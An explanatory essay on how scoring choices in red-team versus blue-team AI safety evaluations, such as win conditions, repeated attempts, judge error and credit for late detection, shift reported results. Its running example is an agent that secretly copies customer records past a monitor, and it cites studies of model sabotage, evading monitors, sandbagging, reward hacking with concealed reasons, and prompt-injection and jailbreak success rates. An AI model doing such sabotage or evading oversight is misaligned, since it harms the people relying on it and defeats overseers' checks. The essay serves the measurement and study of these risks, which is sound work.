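# How scoring rules in red-team versus blue-team games change conclusions about AI safety

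## What a red-versus-blue test is and which rules decide its score

A red-versus-blue test is a staged contest for judging how well a system withstands an adversary. The red team tries to cause a harm that the organisers have defined in advance, and the blue team tries to prevent or at least detect it. The practice comes from computer security, where both teams are traditionally groups of people. NIST, the US standards institute, specifies in its glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* that the blue team defends over "a significant period of time", in realistic conditions, and that a neutral "White Team" referees and helps set the rules. AI developers and government institutes now test AI systems in much the same way, with people or AI models on either side. The evaluator who builds such a test generally also does the White Team's work, which includes choosing the scoring conventions,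 the rules that turn what happened in the game into a result.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers. The agent is a language model that can run commands and use software tools, and it installs updates, clears full disks and restarts crashed programs. A second model, the monitor, reads the record of what the agent does and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. To test this arrangement, an evaluator sets it up on a copy of the servers and has a red team play the agent's part, with the goal of sending customer records to an outside address. The blue team consists of the monitor and the employees who answer its alarms. One play of the game, called an episode, ends with a win or after a fixed number of steps, where a step is one command by the agent. A win condition is the event that ends or decides the episode for one side.

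An alarm usually leads to an audit, which is a closer inspection of an action or a record. A catch is a harmful attempt that the blue team identifies, and a false alarm is a harmless action that it flags. In a silent failure, an attempt fails without anyone noticing and the game continues. For example, the agent tries to open the customer database, lacks the password and goes back to its updates. Detection delay is the time between the start of a harmful act and its detection. After many episodes, the evaluator calculates a safety score, the share of episodes that the blue team wins, or an attack success rate, the share of the red team's goals that a judge counts as met within a stated number of attempts.

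OpenAI uses a monitor like this one on its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that it reviews interactions within 30 minutes after they end and sends suspicious cases to people. A harmful act can be over before the review begins, so it matters a good deal how a test treats acts that are caught late.

### Three kinds of test

In security tests, outsiders attack an AI system or a network that an AI system defends. Many test for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes scenarios in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) paired an ordinary task from the user with a harmful task hidden in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. Other security tests are open competitions. CAISI's *Insights into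 AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, so a rule that fails a model after one successful attack would have hidden those differences. In automated cyber defence, the blue side is a program. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) analyses the CAGE game, in which the program guards a simulated company network. In the AI Cyber Challenge of the US defence research agency, DARPA (2025), the program finds and repairs software flaws.

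Sabotage evaluations measure whether a model can do hidden harm while appearing to do its job. An early set from Anthropic covered steering people towards bad decisions, slipping bugs into code, hiding abilities during testing (sandbagging) and undermining oversight. In auditing evaluations, the red team prepares a model with a hidden flaw and the blue team has to find it. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a red team invented 52 errors in the system that graded a model's answers, taught the model about them, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and conceal its reasons. Three of the four blue teams traced the behaviour to the grading errors and identified the list; the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed. The blue team may also have to sort several models, as in the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*,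 where some of the models were decoys.

Control evaluations assume that the model itself may be the adversary. In the server company, the red team would play the agent as if it had bad intentions, and the evaluator would test whether the monitor, the limits on the agent's access and the employees' audits together prevent the harm. A good result could justify using the agent while its real intentions remain unknown. That result would be convincing only if the red team was strong, because almost any safeguard looks effective against a weak opponent.

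### One transcript and four choices

In one imagined episode of the server game, which lasts 60 steps, the agent installs updates until step 12, when it begins to copy customer records to an outside address. It sends the last records at step 31. The monitor raises an alarm at step 40, so the detection delay is 28 steps. An employee then audits the agent's actions, finds the copying and shuts the agent down.

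The winner depends first on the win condition. If the blue team wins by catching the red team at any point before the last step, blue wins this episode. If the red team wins as soon as all the records are outside the company, red won at step 31, nine steps before the alarm. An evaluator might also require blue to catch red before the copying is complete and red to stay undetected to the end. Neither side met its requirement, so the episode would be a draw.

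Published tests involve the same choice. In SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests from Anthropic, a model works on an ordinary task of about 25 steps and has secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. A monitor rates how suspicious the transcript looks, and the sabotage succeeds only if the model completes both tasks and the rating stays below 80 out of 100. No model succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time. But the strongest models completed the side task without being caught in almost 60 per cent of cases, so much of the reassuringly low success rate comes from requiring them to finish the ordinary task too. Models often failed because they skipped parts of a task or misunderstood the side task. The success rate falls both when a model is bad at sabotage and when the monitor is good at detecting it, so readers can't tell from the rate alone which of the two explains a low score.

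The evaluator can separately choose to give partial credit for late detection. For example, if the blue team's credit falls linearly from 1 at step 12, when the harm begins, to 0 at step 60, the catch at step 40 earns (60 − 40) / (60 − 12), or about 0.42.

The evaluator also sets the length of the episode. If the game had stopped at step 30, the copying would have been unfinished and the monitor would have raised no alarm. Under a rule that counts unfinished games as blue-team wins, the blue team would have won without doing anything.

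The evaluator also has to decide how much an audit reveals. In the account above, the employee can read the whole record, back to step 12. If the audit covered only the command that set off the alarm, and that command looked like routine network traffic, the employee would clear the agent and the red team would reach step 60 undiscovered. The evaluator must also decide what happens after a catch, such as whether the company shuts the agent down for good or only blocks one action and lets the work continue.

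These choices change the safety score. Suppose that in 100 episodes the blue team catches the copying in time in 60, catches it late in 30 and misses it in 10. The score is 90 per cent if any catch counts as a win and 60 per cent if only a timely one does. The evaluator can calculate both figures by re-scoring, which means applying different rules to recorded play. But the recorded teams were playing under the old rules. A red team that knew it had to finish before any alarm might have copied the records faster. To see how both sides adapt, the evaluator has to replay the game, which means running it again under the new rules.

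### The score and the target quantity

The company wants to know something like the chance that the agent will leak customer records during a year of ordinary work. This is the target quantity, which statisticians call an estimand. The score, the share of 100 staged episodes that the monitor wins, is only an estimate of it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to attack success rates and compare them to results in medicine. If 65 per cent of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40 per cent on the old one, those numbers describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who calls the new treatment better is making a claim about other patients, and is also claiming that three-year survival is the right measure, whatever the side effects and the price. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on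 one treatment with three-year survival on the other, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that mismatches of this sort are common in red teaming.

They describe two ways a score can mislead, and a larger sample helps with neither. The measurement may be inaccurate, for example because the judge, often another AI model, makes mistakes about which attacks succeeded. Or the evaluator may have accurately measured the wrong thing. In their example, defining bad behaviour as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus" is precise but has nothing to do with safety.

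Much of the difference in scores comes from the red team. OpenAI had its automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, and human red-teamers attack the same model, GPT-5.1, in the same set of scenarios. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 per cent, so neither figure measures the model alone. The route of attack also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05 per cent of the time when GPT-Red attacked it directly through chat, and more often when attacks came through tools and outside content.

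The number of attempts also affects the score. When CAISI tried each of five harmful tasks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had had the same independent 57 per cent chance on each try, the average after 25 tries would have been nearly 100 per cent. Some attacks must therefore have failed repeatedly while others succeeded easily, and the 57 per cent average combines the two. Which figure the company should use depends on how often a real attacker could try.

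A test can have no blue team at all. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, with their safeguards against cyber misuse disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These results are strong evidence of what the models can do, but they reveal little about how often a guarded company would catch them. The institute noted the same limit in its earlier test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms, so the institute could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended systems.

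Comparisons between developers are the least reliable. OpenAI published a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic published an attack success rate of 31.5 per cent for an agent that uses a web browser. These scores have different target quantities. As VentureBeat pointed out, OpenAI's figure came from known attacks on one kind of input, and Anthropic's came from 129 browser environments and an attacker that adapted as it went. A reader therefore can't subtract 0.963 from 1, compare the resulting 3.7 per cent with Anthropic's 31.5 per cent, and conclude that OpenAI's model is more than eight times harder to hijack.

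### False alarms

A monitor's detection rate is the probability that it raises an alarm given a harmful act. A monitor that flags every session has a detection rate of 100 per cent but is useless, so evaluators also need the false-alarm rate, which *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines as the probability of an alarm given that no intrusion has taken place. Most monitors produce a suspicion score, and the evaluator chooses the threshold that triggers an alarm. Lowering it raises both rates. When the best monitor that Anthropic tried in SHADE-Arena had an 80 per cent chance of spotting a side task, its false-alarm rate was over 20 per cent, which the company judged unworkable in real use.

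How bad a given false-alarm rate is depends on the base rate, the share of sessions that are in fact harmful. Write d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

Suppose the server company has 100,000 sessions, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor with d = 0.8 and f = 0.2. The monitor catches 8 of the 10 harmful sessions and flags 19,998 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 2,500 is real. In a test with 50 harmful and 50 harmless episodes, the same monitor would raise 40 real alarms and 10 false ones, so four in five would be real. Cutting f to 0.001 would reduce the company's false alarms to about 100, and a few employees could check those along with the 8 real ones.

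People tend to overlook the base rate and focus on a test's error rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied this to intrusion detection in 2000, but according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still has no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. The problem also arose in practice in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of software that looks for malicious commands on computers. The software produced far more false alarms than the researchers had expected, but they still preferred having human analysts sift through extra false alarms to missing attacks. That is sensible as long as the analysts can keep up, which they probably could not at 2,500 alarms for each real one.

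A test can measure false alarms only if it includes harmless cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign. With the help of an automated auditing agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The benign models made this harder because they also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, and average scores did not distinguish two of the three saboteurs from them. An auditor given only the three saboteurs could have classified them all correctly by labeling every model a saboteur.

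## Deciding what counts as a win

The server company's evaluator has to define a win before counting any. The red team may get one try at the customer records or several hundred. The evaluator may count every leak against the blue team, or only leaks that the monitor misses. A person or a program also has to read the record of each episode and decide whether a leak happened. Each of these decisions can change the result by tens of percentage points, even with the same agent and monitor.

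### One attempt or many

Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If p is the same for every attempt and no attempt affects another, K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The red team therefore succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attack attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent over 10 attempts, 63 per cent over 100 and 98 per cent over 392. For the same agent, an evaluator who scores each attempt would report a 1 per cent success rate, while one who counts any success in 392 attempts as a red-team win would report a 98 per cent win rate.

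Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which Huang and others compared two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Huang's team reported that their own method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, while an established method called GCG succeeded on 31%. They concluded that their method was more effective. But they had collected 392 responses to each request with their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for judgement, whereas they collected only one response per request with GCG. The 89% is therefore roughly an estimate of how often at least one response in 392 complies, and the 31% of how often a single response does, so these two figures don't show which method works better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG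 392 tries as well.

The same group then sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests, under many different settings of two Llama 2 models. The single-response success rate stayed near 0.2 under all but the most random settings, but the at-least-once rate climbed as the settings made the responses more varied. This is possible because the single-response rate is an average, which doesn't show how the successes are spread across requests. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. One try at each request succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and 49 tries at each still succeed on only 20 per cent of the requests. If every request instead has a 20 per cent chance on each try, one try still succeeds 20 per cent of the time, but 49 tries succeed at least once on almost all the requests.

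An evaluator who knows only the average single-attempt rate, p, can therefore only put limits on the at-least-once rate over K attempts, and has to run the attempts to find the actual rate. It lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)^K, and reaches the upper limit only if every goal is equally hard. CAISI's rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent over 25 attempts, which is between these limits.

An elaborate attack can also look better than it is when it gets more tries than the baseline. Chu and others tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models and allowed each jailbreak about 50 tries per request, but sent the plain request only once as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests and the best jailbreak on 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, with settings that vary the responses, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. Most of the other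 jailbreaks had scored below 60% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the best jailbreak's advantage seems to have come from the extra tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the rates represent quantities worth comparing, which rules out comparing a best-of-392 rate with a single-try rate. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately estimate its quantity. They ask evaluators to write down what counts as success, which population of goals the test goals represent, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources. They also found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Publishing a log of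 every attempt, rather than only a single average, would let readers re-score the results under either the best-of-392 or the single-try rule.

### What developers publish

Developers report such scores in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. VentureBeat compared four developers' documents in 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how success grows with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score, Google published no prompt-injection benchmark, and Meta used AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks.

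For some time Anthropic's figures covered 1, 10 and 100 attempts on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 replaced it with a newer benchmark, reported at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Claude models had come so close to the best possible result on the old one that it hardly distinguished them any more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, uses an enlarged version of the new benchmark. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors in November.)

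The table compares some of these results with the rate the formula gives if every attempt has the same chance of succeeding. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from the September card.

| Model and test | Attempts | Reported success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% | |
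| | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | |
| | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 1 | 0.4% | |
| | 10 | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1, newer benchmark | 1 | 0.1% | |
| | 10 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The formula is badly wrong for the older models at high attempt counts. Over a third of the attacks on Opus 4.5 still failed after 100 tries, so its targets must have varied widely in difficulty. For Fable 5.1, the gap is mostly due to rounding. Anthropic counted five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07 per cent. With that rate, the formula gives 0.7 and 1.0 per cent, which match the reported figures. But because there were only five successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.16 per cent, assuming the runs were independent.

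Comparing the 63 per cent for Opus 4.5 with the 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1 means comparing different benchmarks and numbers of attempts as well as different models. Even the same model can get different scores on a benchmark of the same name. At 15 attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0 per cent in July and 4.8 per cent in September. Between the two tests, the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The September test also included fallbacks, in which a safety classifier hands a request to an older model. Anthropic found that fallbacks made little difference on this benchmark, so the new attacks are the likelier cause of the increase.

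Fallbacks mattered much more in a separate coding test, where attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.26 per cent of attempts. The fallback, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8, answered 95 per cent of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered 369 itself, and no attack on those succeeded. The 9.26 per cent figure is relevant to a customer who wants to know how the product behaves, but it is close to meaningless as a measure of Fable 5.1's own resistance.

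The coding test also shows how the same attempts can support different conclusions. An automated attacker gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and Anthropic publishes both the share of all attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success. In July, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with and without probes, a safeguard that checks incoming content for planted instructions. With the probes on, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45 to 0.41 per cent (from about 36 successes to about 33), but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The probes appear slightly helpful by the first measure and harmful by the second, though chance could easily account for both changes.

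In September, Anthropic repeated the test with a stronger attacker. Probes cut the attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87 to 12.80 per cent of attempts, but the number of broken scenarios only fell from 38 to 36. With 200 tries, an attack that works 2 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of breaking a scenario, so the scenario count barely falls until the success rate per attempt is well below 1 per cent.

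### When an attacker can keep trying

Counting one success in many tries as a red-team win makes sense because real attackers try again, and their earlier failures don't undo a later success. Attackers can also try many victims at once. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that summarises the mail. If every agent had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of obeying the email, the chance that at least one would obey is 63 per cent. Identical agents will probably not be independent, so the attack may well fail everywhere or hijack many agents together. The owner of one inbox might reasonably look at the single-attempt rate, but the email provider needs to know the risk across all thousand inboxes.

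A long run of failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote of a case with 6,000 failed attempts that they offered no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. He still advised against deploying a system in which a planted instruction could cause irreversible damage. In the formula above, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, the success rate at which n failures in a row would still happen one time in twenty. For 6,000 attempts that is 0.05 per cent, and at that rate another 1,000 attempts would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. But this covers only further attempts of the same quality, and 6,000 failures by weaker attackers are little evidence of how the better attacker Willison worried about would do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which derives formulas for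 tests with rare successes, similarly separates the gaps in evidence that more data would close from those that would remain.

At-least-once scoring goes wrong when failed attempts have consequences. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and with probability q it fails, the blue team notices and the attacker is out of the game. Otherwise it is a silent failure and the attacker can try again. To succeed on attempt j, the attacker needs j − 1 silent failures followed by a success, which has probability (1 − p − q)^(j − 1) × p. Adding this up over K attempts gives

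p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^K].

With q = 0 this is the old formula, and p = 0.01 gives 98 per cent over 392 attempts. If the blue team notices one attempt in a thousand, the figure drops to 90 per cent. If the team notices one in twenty, the figure drops to 17 per cent, and further attempts add almost nothing because the attacker has nearly always won or lost by then. So at-least-once scoring is a fair approximation when attempts take little effort and p is much larger than q. An evaluator who has measured only p can't know whether it is much larger than q.

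Attempts may also cost money. An attacker with p = 0.01 needs 100 attempts on average for one success, and if each attempt uses up a $20 account, the success costs $2,000. An attacker might pay that much for a customer database but not for one person's calendar.

Anthropic acknowledges that its coding test deliberately favors the attacker, which trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and each additional attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. The attacker's success in 36 of 40 scenarios is therefore better read as a stress test result than as a forecast. A forecast should be lower, but it is unclear by how much, because the published score does not include the chance of detection.

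### Harm, or harm that nobody notices

Prompt-injection scores usually count only the harm, while sabotage evaluations generally require the red team to do the harm without being detected. Anthropic's 2026 system cards report a stealth success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the harmful side task and its suspicion score stays below a threshold.

Anthropic's original SHADE-Arena rule was stricter because it also required the agent to finish its ordinary work. According to the data company Scale AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 27 per cent of the time under that rule and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15 per cent. An agent that secretly copied the customer records but botched its updates would succeed under the new rule but not the old one, so the older percentages can't serve as a baseline for the newer ones.

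The joint rate is a product:

share of episodes with the harm done × share of those that go unnoticed.

Suppose the server company tests two versions of its setup. In the locked-down version, strict access limits hold the agent to copying the customer records in 40 of 100 episodes, but a poor monitor misses 30 of those 40. In the open version, the agent copies the records in 75 of 100 episodes, and a better monitor misses 30 of those 75. The joint rate, at which the agent copies the records and the monitor misses it, is 30 per cent in both versions (40% × 75% and 75% × 40%).

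Adding the better monitor to the locked-down version, or the stricter limits to the open one, would bring the rate down to 40% × 40%, or 16 per cent. If an evaluator reported only the 30 per cent, the company could not tell which change it needed. The two versions' joint rates would also diverge if a more capable agent learned to get at the records every time. If the monitors performed as before, the rate would rise to 75 per cent in the locked-down version and 40 per cent in the open one.

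Scoring by harm alone would break the tie in the other direction, giving the locked-down version 40 per cent and the open one 75. The company may care most about this comparison if it cannot get leaked records back, since an alarm raised after the last record has gone doesn't undo the leak.

The second factor has to be the share of *completed* harms that go unnoticed, because an agent that never succeeds can still escape detection most of the time. In the locked-down version, the agent fails in 60 of 100 episodes, and the monitor might flag 6 of those. If 84 episodes in total pass without an alarm, 54 of them are failed attempts and only 30 contain a completed theft. Multiplying the 40 per cent success rate by the overall 84 per cent gives 34 per cent instead of the correct 30 per cent.

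The 2026 cards contain some of the information needed to separate the factors. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had a stealth rate of 4 to 5 per cent in SHADE-Arena when the monitor could see its reasoning. In LinuxArena, a similar test on real Linux machines, the rate was below 1 per cent. Opus 5 completed the harmful task there more often than other recent Opus models, but the monitor caught nearly every case. The low stealth rate therefore depends on the monitor, as in the open version of the servers, and a company that used the agent with a weaker monitor could take little reassurance from it.

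Mythos 5.1 did much better as a saboteur. In September, Anthropic reported a SHADE-Arena stealth rate of 16 to 17 per cent when the monitor could see the model's reasoning and about 25 per cent when it could not. In LinuxArena, the stealth rate was about 13 per cent when the model reasoned at length before acting and 22 per cent when it did not. Without lengthy reasoning, the model completed the harmful task in about half of its attempts, which implies that the monitor missed somewhat more than two in five of the completed acts. The model's ability to complete the task and its ability to evade the monitor were therefore both substantial.

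The difference between Opus 5's 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1's 22 per cent is not entirely due to the models. For the September card, Anthropic switched to a newer monitor and reported each model's best result from several sets of red-team instructions, which raised the rates of nearly all the models it tested.

An average across tasks can hide a high success rate on one of them. Anthropic gives each of the 24 SHADE-Arena tasks equal weight, and Opus 5's successes were concentrated in a few. A model that always succeeded at one task and always failed at the rest would have an average success rate of 1/24, or 4.2 per cent. A company whose daily work resembled that one task would get little reassurance from the model's failures at the other 23. Anthropic also excludes attempts that ended in a technical error. If 20 of 100 episodes crash and the red team wins 10, its success rate is 12.5 per cent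 if the crashes are excluded and 10 per cent if they count as blue-team wins. Evaluators face the same choice with episodes that run out of time.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The evaluator needs a judge to apply these rules. In some tests, a program can check the facts, such as whether the records arrived at the outside address. In Anthropic's browser tests, software in the test environment checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. When the harm is in what a model writes, a person or another model usually judges it, and somebody first has to define the harm.

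That definition can fail before any judging begins. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 160 "harmful" requests in Chu's study included questions about how adult websites sell subscriptions and how to use adult dating apps successfully. Few people would call an answer to these a safety failure, but such answers counted as successful attacks. In some categories, more than 80 per cent of the plain requests succeeded on the first try. Chu's team had drawn the categories from AI companies' usage policies, but of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have led to a violation of OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

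Most judges also make mistakes. Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the probability that it counts a real success as a success, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the probability that it counts a failure as one. Real successes contribute TPR × α to the measured rate and failures contribute FPR × (1 − α), so

expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

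Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Attacks succeed against both exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each. But the expected measured success rate is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge is wrong equally often on both, but more of its mistakes on the second are false successes. Equal overall accuracy on two systems is therefore not enough to make their scores comparable.

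One jailbreaking study found that two judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made this mistake with other models. Other researchers have found that models tend to favour their own output when judging. Anthropic tested for this by having Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of bad behaviour, sometimes telling it that another copy of Claude had written them. It was more lenient when told this, but only by 0.1 points out of 10.

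The base-rate problem applies to judges as well as monitors. If the true success rate is 0.1 per cent and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01, the expected measured rate is about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the true rate, and eleven of every twelve recorded successes are false positives. At-least-once scoring makes this worse because each attempt gives the judge another chance to err. If no attack can break the system, a judge with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false positive on each attempt would still report a success rate of 39 per cent at 50 attempts. For scores as low as the newest ones in the table, it is worth having a person check every recorded success, since checking five takes little time.

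If an evaluator knows how often the judge errs, the formula can run backwards:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the two systems above, this formula gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, which both equal 0.5. To use the formula, the evaluator needs people to label a sample of responses from each system, and also from each attack method, because some methods produce garbled answers that judges mistake for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and method, and note that jailbreaking studies rarely do so.

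## Giving credit for late detection

In the server game, the monitor raised its alarm at step 40, nine steps after the last customer record had left the company. A judge can be sure that this was a catch and still not know how much credit it deserves. The evaluator can give full credit for a catch at any time, reduce the credit as the delay grows, or give credit only for catches made before a deadline.

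### One monitor under three rules

Suppose a harm has just begun, 60 steps remain, and the monitor has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the harm at each step, independently of the other steps. Under full credit, the score is the chance that it notices at all:

1 − 0.95^60 = 1 − 0.046 = 0.954, or 95 per cent.

With a five-step deadline, only the first five chances count:

1 − 0.95^5 = 1 − 0.774 = 0.226, or 23 per cent.

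For decaying credit, let a catch at step j earn 1 − j/120, so that the credit falls in a straight line to one half at step 60. The monitor first notices the harm at step j with probability 0.95^(j − 1) × 0.05, and the score is the sum of probability times credit over all 60 steps. Because the credit falls in a straight line, the average delay is enough to work this out. When the monitor catches the harm, it takes 17.1 steps on average, which earns 1 − 17.1/120, or 0.857. The score is therefore

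0.954 × 0.857 = 0.818, or 82 per cent.

The scoring rule can also determine which of two monitors looks better. Suppose a second monitor detects 60 per cent of harms at the first step and never detects the rest. The table compares the two monitors and includes two other ways for credit to decay.

| Rule | Slow but persistent monitor | Immediate or never |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit at any time | 95% | 60% |
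| Credit falls linearly to one half | 82% | 60% |
| Credit falls linearly to zero | 68% | 59% |
| Credit shrinks by 10% per step | 34% | 60% |
| Five-step deadline | 23% | 60% |

The persistent monitor wins under the first three rules and loses under the last two. With a deadline, it needs at least 18 steps to outscore the other monitor. Under "decaying credit", the same monitor can score 82 per cent or 34 per cent depending on the formula, so the phrase is very little help to readers without it.

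Decaying credit can be split into parts with different deadlines. Under the rule that falls to one half, a monitor earns 1/2 for catching a harm by the last step, plus 1/120 for each of 59 earlier deadlines it meets. Over half of the total depends only on whether the monitor ever catches the harm, which is why 82 per cent is much closer to 95 than to 23. It also follows from this split that if one monitor has caught a larger share of harms than another by every step, it scores higher under any rule that never gives more credit for a later catch. If evaluators publish the share caught by each step, readers can apply whichever rule they need.

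### One flagged moment credits the whole incident

Full credit caused years of trouble in anomaly detection, the search for faults and intrusions in streams of measurements. A detector there flags individual moments, while an incident may last for hundreds of them. Researchers usually report a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged moments that belong to an incident) with recall (the share of incident moments that the detector flags):

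F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In 2018, Xu and others introduced point adjustment, a rule that treats every moment of an incident as flagged if the detector flags any moment of it. The reasoning, as Sørbø and Ruocco (2023) explain in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, is that an operator who receives one alert will investigate and find the rest of the incident. This is a sensible reason to give the detector full recall, but the rule also inflates precision.

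Suppose a leak lasts 100 minutes and the monitor raises two one-minute alarms, one during the leak and one on a quiet day. Point adjustment counts all 100 minutes of the leak as detected, so precision is 100/101, or 99 per cent, even though half of the alarms are false, and F1 is 0.995. Without the adjustment, recall is 1 per cent and F1 is 0.02, which is unfair to a monitor that did alert the operator. When one warning is enough, Sørbø and Ruocco recommend calculating precision on the original alarms and recall on whole incidents. The monitor then has a precision of 50 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 0.67.

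The inflation is so large that a detector doesn't need any skill to benefit from it. Gim and Min (2023), in *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function*, derive the recall of a detector that flags moments at random. If each moment has probability θ of going unflagged, an incident of N moments escapes completely with probability θ^N, so the adjusted recall is

1 − θ^N.

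If incidents last 500 moments each and make up 5 per cent of the data, a detector that flags one moment in a hundred at random has an adjusted recall of 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 per cent. Only one in twenty of its alarms falls inside an incident, but each incident it flags at least once counts as 500 correct flags, so its adjusted precision is 84 per cent. Its F1 score is 0.91, compared with less than 0.02 without the adjustment.

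Kim and others showed in 2022 that random scores could match the best published detectors under point adjustment. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, reproduced the effect on synthetic data, where random scores reached an F1 of 0.891 at the best alarm threshold. Long incidents are the main cause, because they give a random detector more chances to raise a correct flag and more credit when it does. Sørbø and Ruocco note that the incidents in the original 2018 work were much shorter than those in some datasets to which later researchers applied the rule.

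### The replacements and a stress test

Researchers proposed several replacements. Kim's group suggested PA%K, which credits the whole incident only if the detector has flagged at least K per cent of it. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that in medical monitoring or intrusion detection, a brief, isolated alarm often explains little and a sustained one is more informative. Other researchers added a deadline, counting an incident as detected only if the detector flags it within its first k moments. A latency-aware version credits only the moments from the first correct flag onwards. Affiliation metrics reward flags for being close in time to an incident, even if they fall outside it.

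PA%K limits the credit for lucky flags but does little to penalize late detection. In an example from Gim and Min, a detector that flags an incident as soon as it begins, but only once, gets an F1 of 0.22 under PA%K with K set to 20. A detector that starts late but flags enough of the incident to meet that threshold gets 0.93. An operator who acts on the first alert would prefer the first detector.

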